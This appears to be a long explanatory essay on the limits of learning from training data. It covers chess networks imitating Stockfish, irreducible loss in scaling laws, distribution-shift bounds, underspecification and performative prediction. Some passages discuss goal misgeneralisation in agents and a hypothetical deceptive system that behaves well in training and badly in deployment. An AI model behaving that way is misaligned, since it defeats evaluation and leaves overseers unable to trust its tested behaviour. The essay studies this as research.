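The largest network is rated 412 Elo points below the engine that made its labels, so it should score about 9% against that engine, counting a draw as half a win. The Elo formula for the expected score of a player rated d points below an opponent is 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)).

The network fails 23 times as many puzzles as the engine, although the puzzle results look closer. Small error rates also add up over a game. A player who blunders on 1% of moves has a 33% chance of blundering at least once in 40 moves.

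The largest network reached a rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, a level Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster, but only 2299 against other programs on the site. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks in *Beyond Search-Imitation* because ratings depend on the pool of opponents and none of the networks has been tested in slow games.

A model that reproduced the labels perfectly would still not be the best possible player. Stockfish made the labels by running a separate short search for each legal move. When it spent about the same total time on a single search of the position, its rating rose from 2711 to 2935. Newer versions with more time are stronger still. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444 in April 2026, though on a different rating scale.

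### Where the 412 points went

Nobody has divided the gap exactly into its causes, but the experiments show roughly how much each could matter.

One cause is that the network receives only the current position, while Stockfish also uses the earlier moves. A game can end in a draw when the same position occurs three times, so the network may draw a winning game by repeating moves. Ruoss and colleagues added a check that resets a move's score to 50% if it would complete a third repetition, but the network still can't plan ahead to avoid one. The missing history mainly weakens the network's play. It probably has little effect on how well the network predicts the labels, because the researchers removed duplicate positions and labelled each remaining one without using the earlier moves.

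The labels also didn't record how many moves a forced checkmate would take. Whenever Stockfish found one, the label was 100%, whether the mate took three moves or five. The network sometimes switched between winning plans without completing any of them, and each extra move gave it another chance to make a mistake. To address this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose the move when the network's top five moves all scored above 99%.

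A shortage of data probably explains little of the gap. Networks with 7 million parameters or more overfitted when trained on only 10,000 games, but not on 100,000, and none of the three main networks overfitted the full dataset.

Larger networks play better, but the gains shrink as the networks grow. Between 9 and 136 million parameters, each doubling added about 60 points, and the next and last doubling added 40. If every further doubling also added 40, a network would need more than 300 billion parameters to reach 2711.

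Leela Chess Zero and AlphaZero, engines whose networks learned by playing against themselves, gained 440 and 478 rating points respectively when a search simulated 400 continuations before each move, with no change to the networks. Both gains exceed the 412-point gap, although the ChessBench networks might have gained a different amount from the same search.

In principle, a network could match the labels without searching. The position almost completely determines what Stockfish will find, so the Bayes risk should be close to zero. But a transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each position, while the engine can follow the critical moves much further. In the three-part split of excess risk, the error from not searching is therefore mostly approximation error. More layers allow more sequential steps of computation. With the number of parameters held constant, small networks solved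 55% of puzzles with two layers and 81% with 16, but 32 layers gave no further improvement.

Leela's value network, which estimates the chance of winning, is 119 points stronger without search than the largest ChessBench network. Leela's network also receives the game history and has a different design, so the gap may not come only from using self-play instead of supervised learning.

### Chess networks since 2024

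Network design strongly affected performance. The ChessBench networks took the board as a line of text, in which the two ends of a diagonal are far apart. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) introduced the Chessformer, which learns how each pair of squares is related. It matched the largest ChessBench network on puzzles and was rated 48 points higher, while using one thirtieth of the computation per move. Its training games also differed, so the design may not explain all of the improvement.

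A student network can also evaluate some positions more accurately than Stockfish. In one game between Leela and Stockfish, Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and rated its own position as almost certainly winning, but the game ended in a draw. Monroe and Chalmers found that their network, without any search, assigned a 76% probability to a draw. The network was trained on Leela's games instead of Stockfish's evaluations.

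*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) improved the design so that the relations between squares depend on the position. When rating every legal move, its 191-million-parameter network scored 2466 and solved 97.2% of the puzzles, compared with 2299 and 94.2% for the largest ChessBench network in the same test. Among much smaller networks trained on the same data, the new way of representing squares added 83 points over a simple one, so this gain comes from the design.

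Monroe and colleagues trained the new network entirely by supervised learning, using games that an earlier Leela network had played against itself with search. The new network learned to predict the weight the search gave each move and the final result of each game. They note that the highest possible accuracy on these labels is well below 100%, because self-play is partly random and some positions have several best moves. The Bayes risk is therefore above zero, unlike with the ChessBench labels.

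The best searchless player of 2026 is still about 245 rating points below the engine that labelled ChessBench, although ratings from different tournaments are only roughly comparable. For example, Monroe and colleagues rate a value network from an older Leela design at 2168, while Ruoss and colleagues rate theirs at 2418, though the two may not be the same network.

Miłosz and colleagues point to a limit of imitation. The Chessformer copies a player that searches, but it has to play without searching. The moves a search examines most often are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that can't search, and such a player also reaches different positions from one that can. In 71% of the puzzles the Chessformer failed, the right move was its second choice.

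Miłosz and colleagues therefore let the network play against itself without search for 2,000 training steps and rewarded it for good results. Puzzle accuracy rose by about one percentage point from 93.9%, and the best variant gained 17 rating points (±8). They warn that the gain is probably overstated, because they picked the best of many variants.

In a control experiment, the same network received supervised training on puzzles alone. It solved 96.8% of the test puzzles, more than any of the self-play versions, but lost 258 rating points. The loss may have occurred because puzzles always contain a winning idea, while most positions in a game do not. More supervised data from one part of the domain made the network worse at the domain as a whole. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) examines the related problem of positions unlike those in the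 training games.

### Reading the Bayes risk off a curve

Most domains have no teacher to compare with. Developers of language models instead train models of many sizes, measure their losses and fit a curve. A common formula comes from the 2022 work of Hoffmann and colleagues on a model called Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average loss on new text, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens (words or parts of words). The other letters are fitted constants. As N and D grow, the last two terms approach zero, leaving only E, which researchers call the irreducible loss. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) gives the usual interpretation of E as the entropy of natural text.

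This interpretation has a sound basis. As in the imitation of experts, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities q(y) equal the true ones p(y), here for the next token. It splits exactly into two parts:

−Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log (p(y)/q(y))

The first part is the entropy, which depends only on the text, and the second is zero when q equals p. The entropy is therefore the Bayes risk, and the second part is the excess risk, as *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explains.

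In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) refitted the formula to the Chinchilla data and found E = 1.82, A = 478, B = 2,144, α = 0.347 and β = 0.367. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives a loss of 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.07 = 1.97. The 1.82, about 92% of that loss, would be unavoidable.

But E is only the value at which the fitted curve would end, and small measurement errors can change it substantially. Suppose data are unlimited and three models, each ten times as large as the one before, have losses of 3.00, 2.60 and 2.36. The improvements are 0.40 and 0.24, so the second is 0.6 times the first. If this ratio holds for larger models, all future improvements add up to 0.36, and the curve ends at 2.00. If the third loss had been 2.34, the curve would end at 1.86, and if it had been 2.38, at 2.11. Changing one measurement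 by less than 1% therefore changes the largest model's estimated excess risk from 0.36 to 0.48 or 0.27.

The choice of formula also matters. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted curves to six models from the Pythia series and found that leaving out the constant changed the exponent by a factor of nearly two. They also found that separate curves for each model size fit the Chinchilla data much better than the single formula, which they say has no theoretical basis. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) compares two designs for models that handle images and text. Its fitted exponents and the predicted point at which one design overtakes the other both depend on the assumed irreducible loss.

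Some work substitutes the best result so far for the best possible one. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) usually estimates the irreducible error by fitting a curve, but in the few cases where the available models don't allow this, it uses the lowest loss that any of them achieved. In those cases, the best model has zero excess risk by definition.

*Scaling Laws for Masked-Reconstruction Transformers on Single-Cell Transcriptomics* (2026) applied the same method outside language, fitting a curve to 18 training runs on gene activity in 200,000 cells. It converted the curve's constant term into about 2.3 bits of unavoidable uncertainty for each hidden value. The estimate is preliminary and assumes that the errors follow a bell curve of the same width everywhere.

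### How low can the loss on English go?

In an artificial domain, researchers can calculate the Bayes risk, which is the lowest possible average loss. Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers to predict random walks on a graph, where the walker moves from each point to one of about 13 neighbours with equal probability. The Bayes risk for this task is about 2.6, roughly the natural logarithm of the number of neighbours.

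The best possible performance on natural language cannot be calculated, because the process that generates the text is unknown. Barkeshli and colleagues conclude that the entropy of natural language has no intrinsic definition. Their fits for small transformers gave constants of 3.18 and 2.80, compared with 1.82 for the Chinchilla data. The models, texts and amount of context all differed, so these results do not contradict each other, but they show that a fitted constant describes a particular setup rather than English in general.

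The Bayes risk depends on how much earlier text the model sees. Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text and thought that the uncertainty levelled off after about 100 characters of context. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) repeated the test with four language models and far longer contexts. The loss on web text was still falling slowly at around 10,000 characters of context, while the loss on poetry seemed to level off.

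A model's loss is only an upper bound on the entropy. Scheibner and colleagues say their web results are even consistent with an entropy per character that falls to zero in very long texts. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that entropy estimates for language converge extremely slowly, so it is hard to tell a real trend from an effect of limited text.

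*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (November 2026) extrapolated from the losses of publicly released models to estimate the irreducible loss, the lowest that any model could reach, at 0.593 bits per byte of text for contexts of 512 bytes. One of those models, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638. If the estimate is right, the best possible loss is only about 7% lower than that. The paper also considers values of the irreducible loss up to about 0.638, and at the top of that range Kimi-K2-Base would already be optimal.

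### Are data from the domain the best data?

The common claim assumes that a system should learn from data in its own domain. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected advanced AI to consist of many services that each focus on a task, and held that combining focused skills is the best way to build broad capabilities. But even a system with a focused task can learn from broad data. Drexler's example was machine translation, which learns from open-ended text and could benefit from extensive knowledge of the world. After GPT-4 appeared, Drexler acknowledged that one general model can provide many services, and that its generality makes it easier to specialise.

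Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that, with limited resources, a system that concentrates on one task should outperform one that has to cover many. Training on several tasks can also cause negative transfer, in which the tasks compete for the same parameters or push them in opposite directions. Their main example is AlphaFold, which made large advances in predicting protein structures with a design and training specific to that problem. They doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry could match AlphaFold unless it contained a specialised part for proteins.

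Goldfeder and colleagues report no experiments of their own. Their argument relies partly on the no-free-lunch theorem, which averages over all conceivable tasks and so can't show that specialists perform better on real ones. They also accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure. They add that self-supervised training, which needs no human labels, has matched or beaten supervised training even where labels were plentiful. Both points favor starting with broad data.

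In chess, small specialist models beat older general ones. The smallest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained, with 9 million parameters, solved 88.9% of test puzzles and was rated 2054 against programs on Lichess. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model, solved 66.5% and was rated 1755. Specialists also predict human moves more accurately. Monroe and colleagues report 55.4% accuracy for a network with 5 million parameters and 53.7% for GPT-3.5, which they list at 175 billion.

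Newer general models make the comparison less one-sided. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (Tang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes training a general language model with 4 billion parameters on chess. Before this training, the model could solve almost no chess puzzles. Stockfish provided the solutions to about 40,000 puzzles, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote an explanation for each as if it did not already know the solution. After supervised training on these explanations, the small model found the right first move in 40.9% of 900 test puzzles, compared with 40.8% for Gemini 3 Flash without access to the solutions. Reinforcement learning on other puzzles, with a reward for each correct answer, raised the small model's score to 48.1%.

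| Model | Correct first moves | Average length of answer, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.7% | 12,193 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.4% | 3,182 |
| Specialised 4-billion-parameter model | 48.1% | 178 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.8% | 6,418 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.6% | 3,227 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 20.0% | 11,249 |

The specialist beat most of the general models while giving far shorter answers, but the two strongest general models were well ahead of it. The general models all date from 2025, and their developers have since released better ones.

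These results do not isolate the effect of broad training, because the models differ in size and computing budget and the specialist began as a general model. A controlled test would give two networks of equal size the same chess examples and the same total computation, but train only one of them broadly beforehand.

Chess is also an unusually favourable domain for a specialist model, because an engine can easily label billions of positions. Medicine and law have no comparable source of correct answers. Goldfeder and colleagues note that large, reliably labelled datasets are often unavailable outside curated benchmarks, and they recommend self-supervised training to give specialist models general knowledge first.

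## Why does the guarantee cover only the training distribution?

The guarantee covers only the training distribution because risk is an average, and the training distribution sets the weights. Let p(x) be the frequency of input x in the training distribution and e(x) the predictor's average loss on that input. The risk is then

R = Σ p(x) e(x)

If an input never occurs in training, p(x) is zero, and the predictor can give any answer to it without changing the risk. Two predictors that differ only on such inputs have the same risk, so if one is optimal, the other is too, and more examples from the same distribution cannot distinguish them.

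Inputs that are rare in training contribute so little to the risk that a predictor can have low risk and still be wrong on all of them.

### How far the risk can rise

Let q(x) be the frequency of input x in the deployment distribution. Suppose the only change is covariate shift, in which inputs become more or less common but the correct answer to each one stays the same. Then e(x) does not change, and the deployment risk is

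Σ q(x) e(x) = Σ [q(x)/p(x)] p(x) e(x) ≤ ν Σ p(x) e(x)

where ν is the largest value of q(x)/p(x). The deployment risk is therefore at most ν times the risk on the training distribution. Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, give the same bound for excess risk. For continuous inputs, they define ν as the smallest number for which no set of inputs is more than ν times as common in deployment as in training.

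For example, suppose snow appears in 0.05% of a driving system's training examples, and the system then operates in a region where snow appears in 20% of cases. Snowy inputs become 400 times as common, so ν = 400. If the system is wrong on every snowy input and right on all others, its error rate is 0.05% in training and 20% in use. The bound is 400 × 0.05% = 20%, which equals the error rate in use. A test on 10,000 examples from the training distribution would include about five snowy ones, and the system would score about 99.95%.

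The bound is exact here because all the errors fall on the inputs that become more common. Another system might also have an error rate of 0.05% on the training distribution but make all its mistakes in clear weather. Its error rate in use would be 0.04%, about 500 times lower than the first system's.

If ν is finite, a method whose excess risk approaches zero on the training distribution is also consistent in deployment, but it may need far more data. With ν = 400, guaranteeing an excess risk of at most 1% in deployment requires an excess risk of at most 0.0025% on the training distribution. That takes 400 times as much data as without the shift if the excess risk falls like 1/n, and 160,000 times as much if it falls like 1/√n. If deployment includes inputs that never occur in training, ν is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

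The bound can also be far too pessimistic. Simchowitz and colleagues tightened it for problems where the best prediction is the sum of a part based on a simple feature and a part based on a complex one. Training usually learns the simple part much more accurately, so a large change in the simple feature does less harm. Suppose combinations of the two features become up to 400 times as common, but values of the complex feature only up to twice as common. If the excess risk in training is 0.01, and the simple part accounts for 0.0001 of it, the ordinary bound is 400 × 0.01 = 4, while the tighter one is 2 × (400 × 0.0001 + 2 × 0.01) = 0.12. In experiments on image recognition and imitation learning, neural networks were also more robust to changes in simple features than in complex ones.

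### Predictors that tie in training and differ elsewhere

A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different predictors with about the same risk on the training distribution. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a standard model of an epidemic. At the start, each infected person infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days on average, so infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day. Early case counts therefore determine only this difference, not β or D separately.

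For instance, β = 1.3 with D = 1 and β = 0.4 with D = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. But about 3% of the population is ill at the peak if the infection lasts one day, compared with about 40% if it lasts ten days. If an engineer fits the model by gradient descent, the forecast depends on the arbitrary values at which the search starts.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in large neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, which determines random choices such as the starting weights. Their accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of them, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.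 Accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict which copies would do better on the pixelated ones. A larger network that had first trained on a much bigger image collection was more accurate but showed similar variation on some kinds of distorted image.

Other fields gave similar results:

- Ten networks that detect eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test.
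- A thousand genetic predictors of eye pressure performed about equally well on British patients, but their ranking there had only a weak correlation (0.135) with their ranking on other patients.
- Copies of the language model BERT had similar accuracy at judging whether two sentences mean the same, but relied on gender stereotypes about jobs to very different degrees.

A shortcut in the training data is a different problem from underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious ones. The ink helps predict the training labels, so the optimal predictor has to use it, and retraining with another seed would not help. With underspecification, one of the tied predictors may work well in deployment, but nothing in the training procedure favors it.

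*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result for 270 small transformers trained to classify strings of brackets. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was correctly nested, or had neither property, so a model could classify them all by counting or by checking the nesting. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on strings of this kind. On strings such as ")(", where the two rules disagree, some models counted and others checked the nesting. A small group looked only at the first bracket, a rule that would have failed on the training data. The number of layers, the penalty on large weights and the random seed all affected which rule a model followed. Li and colleagues could often predict a model's behaviour on the unfamiliar strings by examining how it processed familiar ones.

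Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (September 2026) found an even larger contrast in speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, they adapted a speech model to 460 hours of audiobook recordings six times, changing only the seed. The six error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on new audiobook recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of speech. The run that scored best on audiobooks had the highest error rate on Common Voice.

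More data reduced the effect of the seed only in some cases. Going from 460 to 960 hours and adding more varied recordings made the seed matter less for most of the fairness measures in Ginjala and colleagues' study. But going from 100 to 460 hours of the same clean speech increased the variation between seeds, and so did training for three passes over the data instead of one. Variety may therefore matter more than quantity, although the direct comparison of the two was inconclusive. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that variation between seeds also means that more evidence is needed to call one medical-imaging model better than another.

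### Agents that learn the wrong goal

The same kind of tie occurs in reinforcement learning, where a system called an agent learns from rewards for its actions instead of labelled examples. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it must avoid obstacles and reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

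The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. But "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

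Success rates can make such a failure hard to see. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may be only because the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time, although its training had not shown whether colour or shape defined the goal.

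Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two settings of a model's parameters can both do well in training but behave differently afterwards. The model's design and chance determine which one training finds. Their definition of goal misgeneralization concerns only behaviour, so it does not require the model to represent a goal internally.

In one example, the researchers gave DeepMind's language model Gopher ten sample dialogues in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before calculating a result. When they then asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?". This reply fitted the rule "ask at least one question, then calculate", which had worked in all ten dialogues.

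Another agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that used a wrong order, the agent kept following and received repeated penalties. Its skill at following made its score worse than that of an agent acting at random, which would usually have scored around zero.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved that training can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal when few training levels distinguish that goal from the intended one. If the two goals call for different behaviour in a share α of the training levels, and scores run from 0 to 1, an agent that always pursues the wrong goal falls at most α short of the best average score. Training that stops within α of the best score may therefore return this agent.

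If such levels make up a share β of deployment, and the agent falls more than C short of the best score on each, its average shortfall is more than βC. With the frequencies from the snow example, an agent that scores almost zero on these levels is at most 0.05% below the best score in training but nearly 20% below it in deployment. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. How often it occurs depends on what the model learns most easily.

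In three simple maze games, Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of training levels that distinguished the two goals. In two of the games, agents learned the wrong goal until that share reached about 10%. In the third, 1% was enough. Together with the 2% that worked in CoinRun, these results suggest that no single share is safe for every task.

### Average performance and the worst input

A low average loss is even weaker evidence of good performance on the worst input, which may be extremely rare. People exploit this with adversarial examples, which are inputs they have changed slightly to cause a mistake.

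Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels and the correct answer depends on the shape it shows. The pixels also happen to be 0.04 brighter on average in "yes" images and 0.04 darker in "no" images, with independent random variation of standard deviation 1. A predictor can ignore the shape and add up the brightness of all the pixels. The sum averages +400 for "yes" and −400 for "no", with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the wrong answer for only about 3 images in 100,000.

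If an attacker darkens every pixel of a "yes" image by 0.08, much less than the normal variation, the average sum falls from +400 to −400 and the predictor almost always answers "no", although the shape has not changed. If each pixel instead becomes brighter or darker by 0.08 at random, the changes nearly cancel out and the sum typically moves by only about 8. Random testing would therefore almost never reveal the weakness. A predictor that uses the shape has almost the same risk on the training distribution but is not affected by the attack.

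D'Amour and colleagues analysed a related case mathematically, using a simple network whose first layer has fixed random weights. For any such network, shifting all the inputs slightly in a suitable direction could triple the risk. The same shift hardly affected another network that had different random weights but the same risk on the training distribution.

Another approach is to train for the worst case instead of the average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied training in which an adversary keeps choosing levels with the highest regret, which is how far the agent falls short of the best possible score. If an agent can recognise each level, a perfect one would have zero regret on all of them. An agent within ε of the best achievable worst-case regret therefore has regret of at most ε on every level, and also on every mixture of levels.

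This guarantee covers only the levels the adversary can choose. It also requires that the agent receive correct rewards on those levels and that the adversary find the difficult ones. In one maze game, all the adversarial methods taught the right goal when 1% of the original levels distinguished it from the wrong one, whereas ordinary training needed about 10%. But each method Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested could still fail when such levels were too rare or absent. In the most complex game, one method that estimated the shortfall poorly did worse than ordinary training.

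### Would a perfect loss be enough?

Some researchers argue that perfect optimisation would rule out such failures. Wentworth (2020) defended one version of this view in the forum post *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*. If every system that does well in training also does well in deployment, and training finds the best system, then that system must do well in deployment, whatever happens inside it. A failure in deployment must therefore come from imperfect optimisation, or from a training objective and environment that do not match the intended use.

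The argument is valid, but a critic in the comments pointed out that its first assumption is broad. No training environment contains every dangerous situation a system might meet, so nearly every failure in use would count as a mismatch. Wentworth replied that the training environment need not be identical to the one where the system is used, as long as the system is robust to the changes that matter. In a later version of the argument, robustness is a separate assumption.

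Evan Hubinger proposed judging an objective by the systems that would be optimal for it given unlimited data from both training and deployment. The argument for this was that, in supervised learning, a perfect loss requires the correct answer to every input, however rare. A deceptive system that behaves well in training and badly in deployment would get at least one of these inputs wrong, so its loss could not be perfect.

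Wentworth objected that a perfect loss is often impossible because, for example, patients with and without cancer may have identical MRI images. Suppose 30% of patients with a particular image have cancer in the training distribution, but 60% do in the deployment distribution. The best answer in training is "no", which is wrong for 60% of these patients in deployment.

Adding deployment data does not always solve the problem, because the best answer on the combined data depends on the proportions of the two sources. If the image is equally common in both distributions, "yes" becomes the better answer only when more than two thirds of the combined data come from deployment. The frequency-ratio bound does not apply here, because the correct answers have changed.

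Zero risk on the training distribution guarantees perfect performance in deployment if each input has one correct answer and every deployment input has a positive probability in training, because any mistake would then make the risk greater than zero. But the risk has to be exactly zero. In the snow example, a training error of 0.05% was enough to allow a 20% error rate in deployment. The coverage condition is also easy to break. One commenter imagined adding a 0 to every training input and a 1 to every deployment input. A predictor could then use that digit to answer perfectly in training and arbitrarily in deployment.

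### When training data are enough for a new distribution

Many systems work well on inputs unlike any in their training data. The frequency-ratio bound cannot explain this, because the ratio is infinite for such inputs. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) shows when such generalisation is justified. Its learner chooses one way to describe inputs from a list, such as by shape or colour, and then uses nearest-neighbour voting, with closeness measured by that description.

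They assume that at least one description on the list meets three conditions:

- It keeps all the information needed for the best predictions on the training distribution, and leaves a clear gap between inputs with different best answers.
- Under this description, every deployment input is close to some training input.
- Training and deployment inputs that are close together have the same best answer.

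Given a description known to meet these three conditions, a learner can bring its deployment risk as close as desired to the Bayes risk of the deployment distribution using labelled training data alone. Usually no such description is known in advance, and we can use training data to test only the first condition. Training data are therefore sufficient if every description that passes this test also meets the other two conditions.

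If even one description passes the test but fails another condition, success is no longer guaranteed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that for any learner that succeeds on such a problem, there is an almost identical problem on which it fails. At arbitrarily large sample sizes, the learner has at least a one-in-four chance of an error more than 25 percentage points above the Bayes risk on that second problem.

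Suppose a learner trains on the lines and gems from the maze experiment, with yellow lines labelled "yes" and red gems labelled "no", and the correct answer depends on shape. Both shape and colour predict the training labels perfectly.

| Situation | What rules out colour |
|---|---|
| Training also includes red lines with the label "yes" | The training data, because colour no longer predicts the labels |
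| Deployment consists of blue lines and blue gems | Unlabelled deployment images, because the shapes are familiar but the colour is not |
| Deployment consists of red lines and yellow gems | Labelled deployment images, because all the shapes and colours are familiar |

In the last case, a single correctly labelled red line is enough, because the learner is choosing between only two descriptions. With a longer list, the number of labelled deployment examples needed depends on how complex the list is. If the learner must select K relevant features from D possible ones, Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that their measure of complexity is at most K log D. Selecting ten features from a million instead of a thousand therefore only doubles this limit.

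Nobody can confirm all three conditions from training data alone, because two of them concern the deployment distribution. An engineer who relies on them needs data from deployment or a reason to believe the same features will determine the answer there.

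## How do deployment data differ from training data, and what does it cost?

Deployment data can contain different inputs from the training data, or the same inputs can have different correct answers. Sometimes the system itself causes the difference. Measured losses range from a few percentage points of accuracy to almost all of a system's accuracy.

### Six sources of difference

| What happens | Example | What differs from the training data |
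|---|---|---|
| Inputs change in frequency (covariate shift) | A speech recogniser trained mainly on adults gets calls from children | How often each input occurs, but not its correct answer |
| Outcomes change in frequency | An epidemic makes a disease 20 times as common | How likely the disease is, given the same symptoms |
| The right answer changes | A new tax law allows a deduction that the old law ruled out | The correct answer to the same question |
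| The sample is biased from the start | A bank knows only whether the applicants it approved repaid their loans | The applicants, because the records leave out everyone the bank turned down |
| People react to the predictions | Drivers avoid a road after an app predicts a traffic jam | The outcome that the app tried to predict |
| The system's own actions lead to new situations | A self-driving car drifts towards the kerb, where no driver in the data ever went | The situations in which the system has to act |

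The frequency-ratio bound is reliable only in the first row. In the next four rows, the best answer to an input can change, as it did for the MRI images, and the last row can involve situations that never occurred in training.

Suppose a symptom occurs in 90% of people with a disease and 5% of people without it. If 1% of patients have the disease, only about 15% of those with the symptom have the disease, so the most accurate predictor always predicts "no disease" and is wrong 1% of the time. If an epidemic raises the share of patients with the disease to 20%, about 82% of those with the symptom have the disease. The old predictor is now wrong 20% of the time, while one that predicts disease whenever the symptom is present would be wrong only 6% of the time.

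Training on a biased sample can make a predictor inaccurate in deployment even if nothing changes over time. Suppose 20% of low-income applicants would default on a loan. Loan officers met them in person and approved only those who seemed reliable, of whom 5% defaulted. If the records do not include the officers' impressions, the predictor that best fits the records assigns every low-income applicant a 5% risk of default. A bank that replaces its officers with this predictor and approves all low-income applicants will have four times as many defaults as it expects.

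### Predictions that change the outcome

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Engineers usually treat the resulting change in the data as ordinary distribution shift and retrain the model on the new data, but the new model then changes the data again.

Suppose a trip on a road takes 30 minutes. An app predicts 30 minutes, so some drivers choose another road and the trip takes 25. After retraining, the app predicts 25 minutes, so some drivers return and the trip takes 27.5. If each minute added to the prediction shortens the trip by half a minute, further retraining brings the prediction and the actual time together at about 26.7 minutes. If each added minute shortened the trip by more than a minute, the gap between them would grow with every retraining.

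Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data its own use produces. They worked out when repeated retraining converges to such a model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result to any online learning method whose average regret goes to zero. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey, also describes retraining methods that penalize large changes from one model to the next.

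A stable model can still perform poorly. Suppose a website shows visitors a predicted probability p that they will like a film, and seeing it changes the actual probability to 0.1 + 0.8p. A prediction of 0.5 is stable because half of the visitors then like the film, but its average squared error is 0.25. If the site predicted 1, 90% of visitors would like the film and the error would be only 0.10. Predicting 0 would give the same error. Yet repeated retraining leads to 0.5 from any starting point, even though it has the highest error of any prediction.

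*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a mathematical example of this kind, in which methods for finding stable points converge to the worst possible model. The lowest error is not always desirable either, since this website would achieve it by swaying its visitors.

### How an imitator's mistakes add up

A system that acts, such as a robot, affects which inputs it receives next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed how this can affect a system that learns to copy an expert's recorded actions.

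Suppose the expert makes no mistakes. Let ε be the imitator's average error rate per step in the situations that the expert reaches, and let T be the number of steps in the task. If a mistake had no effect on later steps, the imitator would make εT mistakes on average. But one mistake may put the imitator in a situation that no demonstration covers, where it makes more mistakes. Ross and Bagnell proved that the expected number of mistakes can then grow with the square of the task's length, up to εT².

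With ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, this is the difference between 0.1 and 100 wrong steps. To see how 100 wrong steps can arise, suppose the imitator errs with probability 0.1 on the first step and never on later steps the expert would reach. Its average error rate over the expert's 1,000 steps is 0.1/1,000 = 0.0001. But if it never recovers from a mistake on the first step, it gets all 1,000 steps wrong in one run out of ten, an average of 100 wrong steps per run.

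The cost is lower if the mistakes happen at other times or if the imitator can recover.

| When mistakes happen and what follows | Expected wrong steps out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| At any step, with no effect on later steps | 0.1 |
| At any step, and later steps are wrong until a second mistake cancels the first | 47 |
| At any step, and all later steps are wrong | 48 |
| Only at the first step, and all later steps are wrong | 100 |

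A test on recorded expert situations would show 99.99% accuracy in all four cases. The second row uses a formula by Kääriäinen, cited in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010). The third row adds up the probability that a mistake has already happened by each step.

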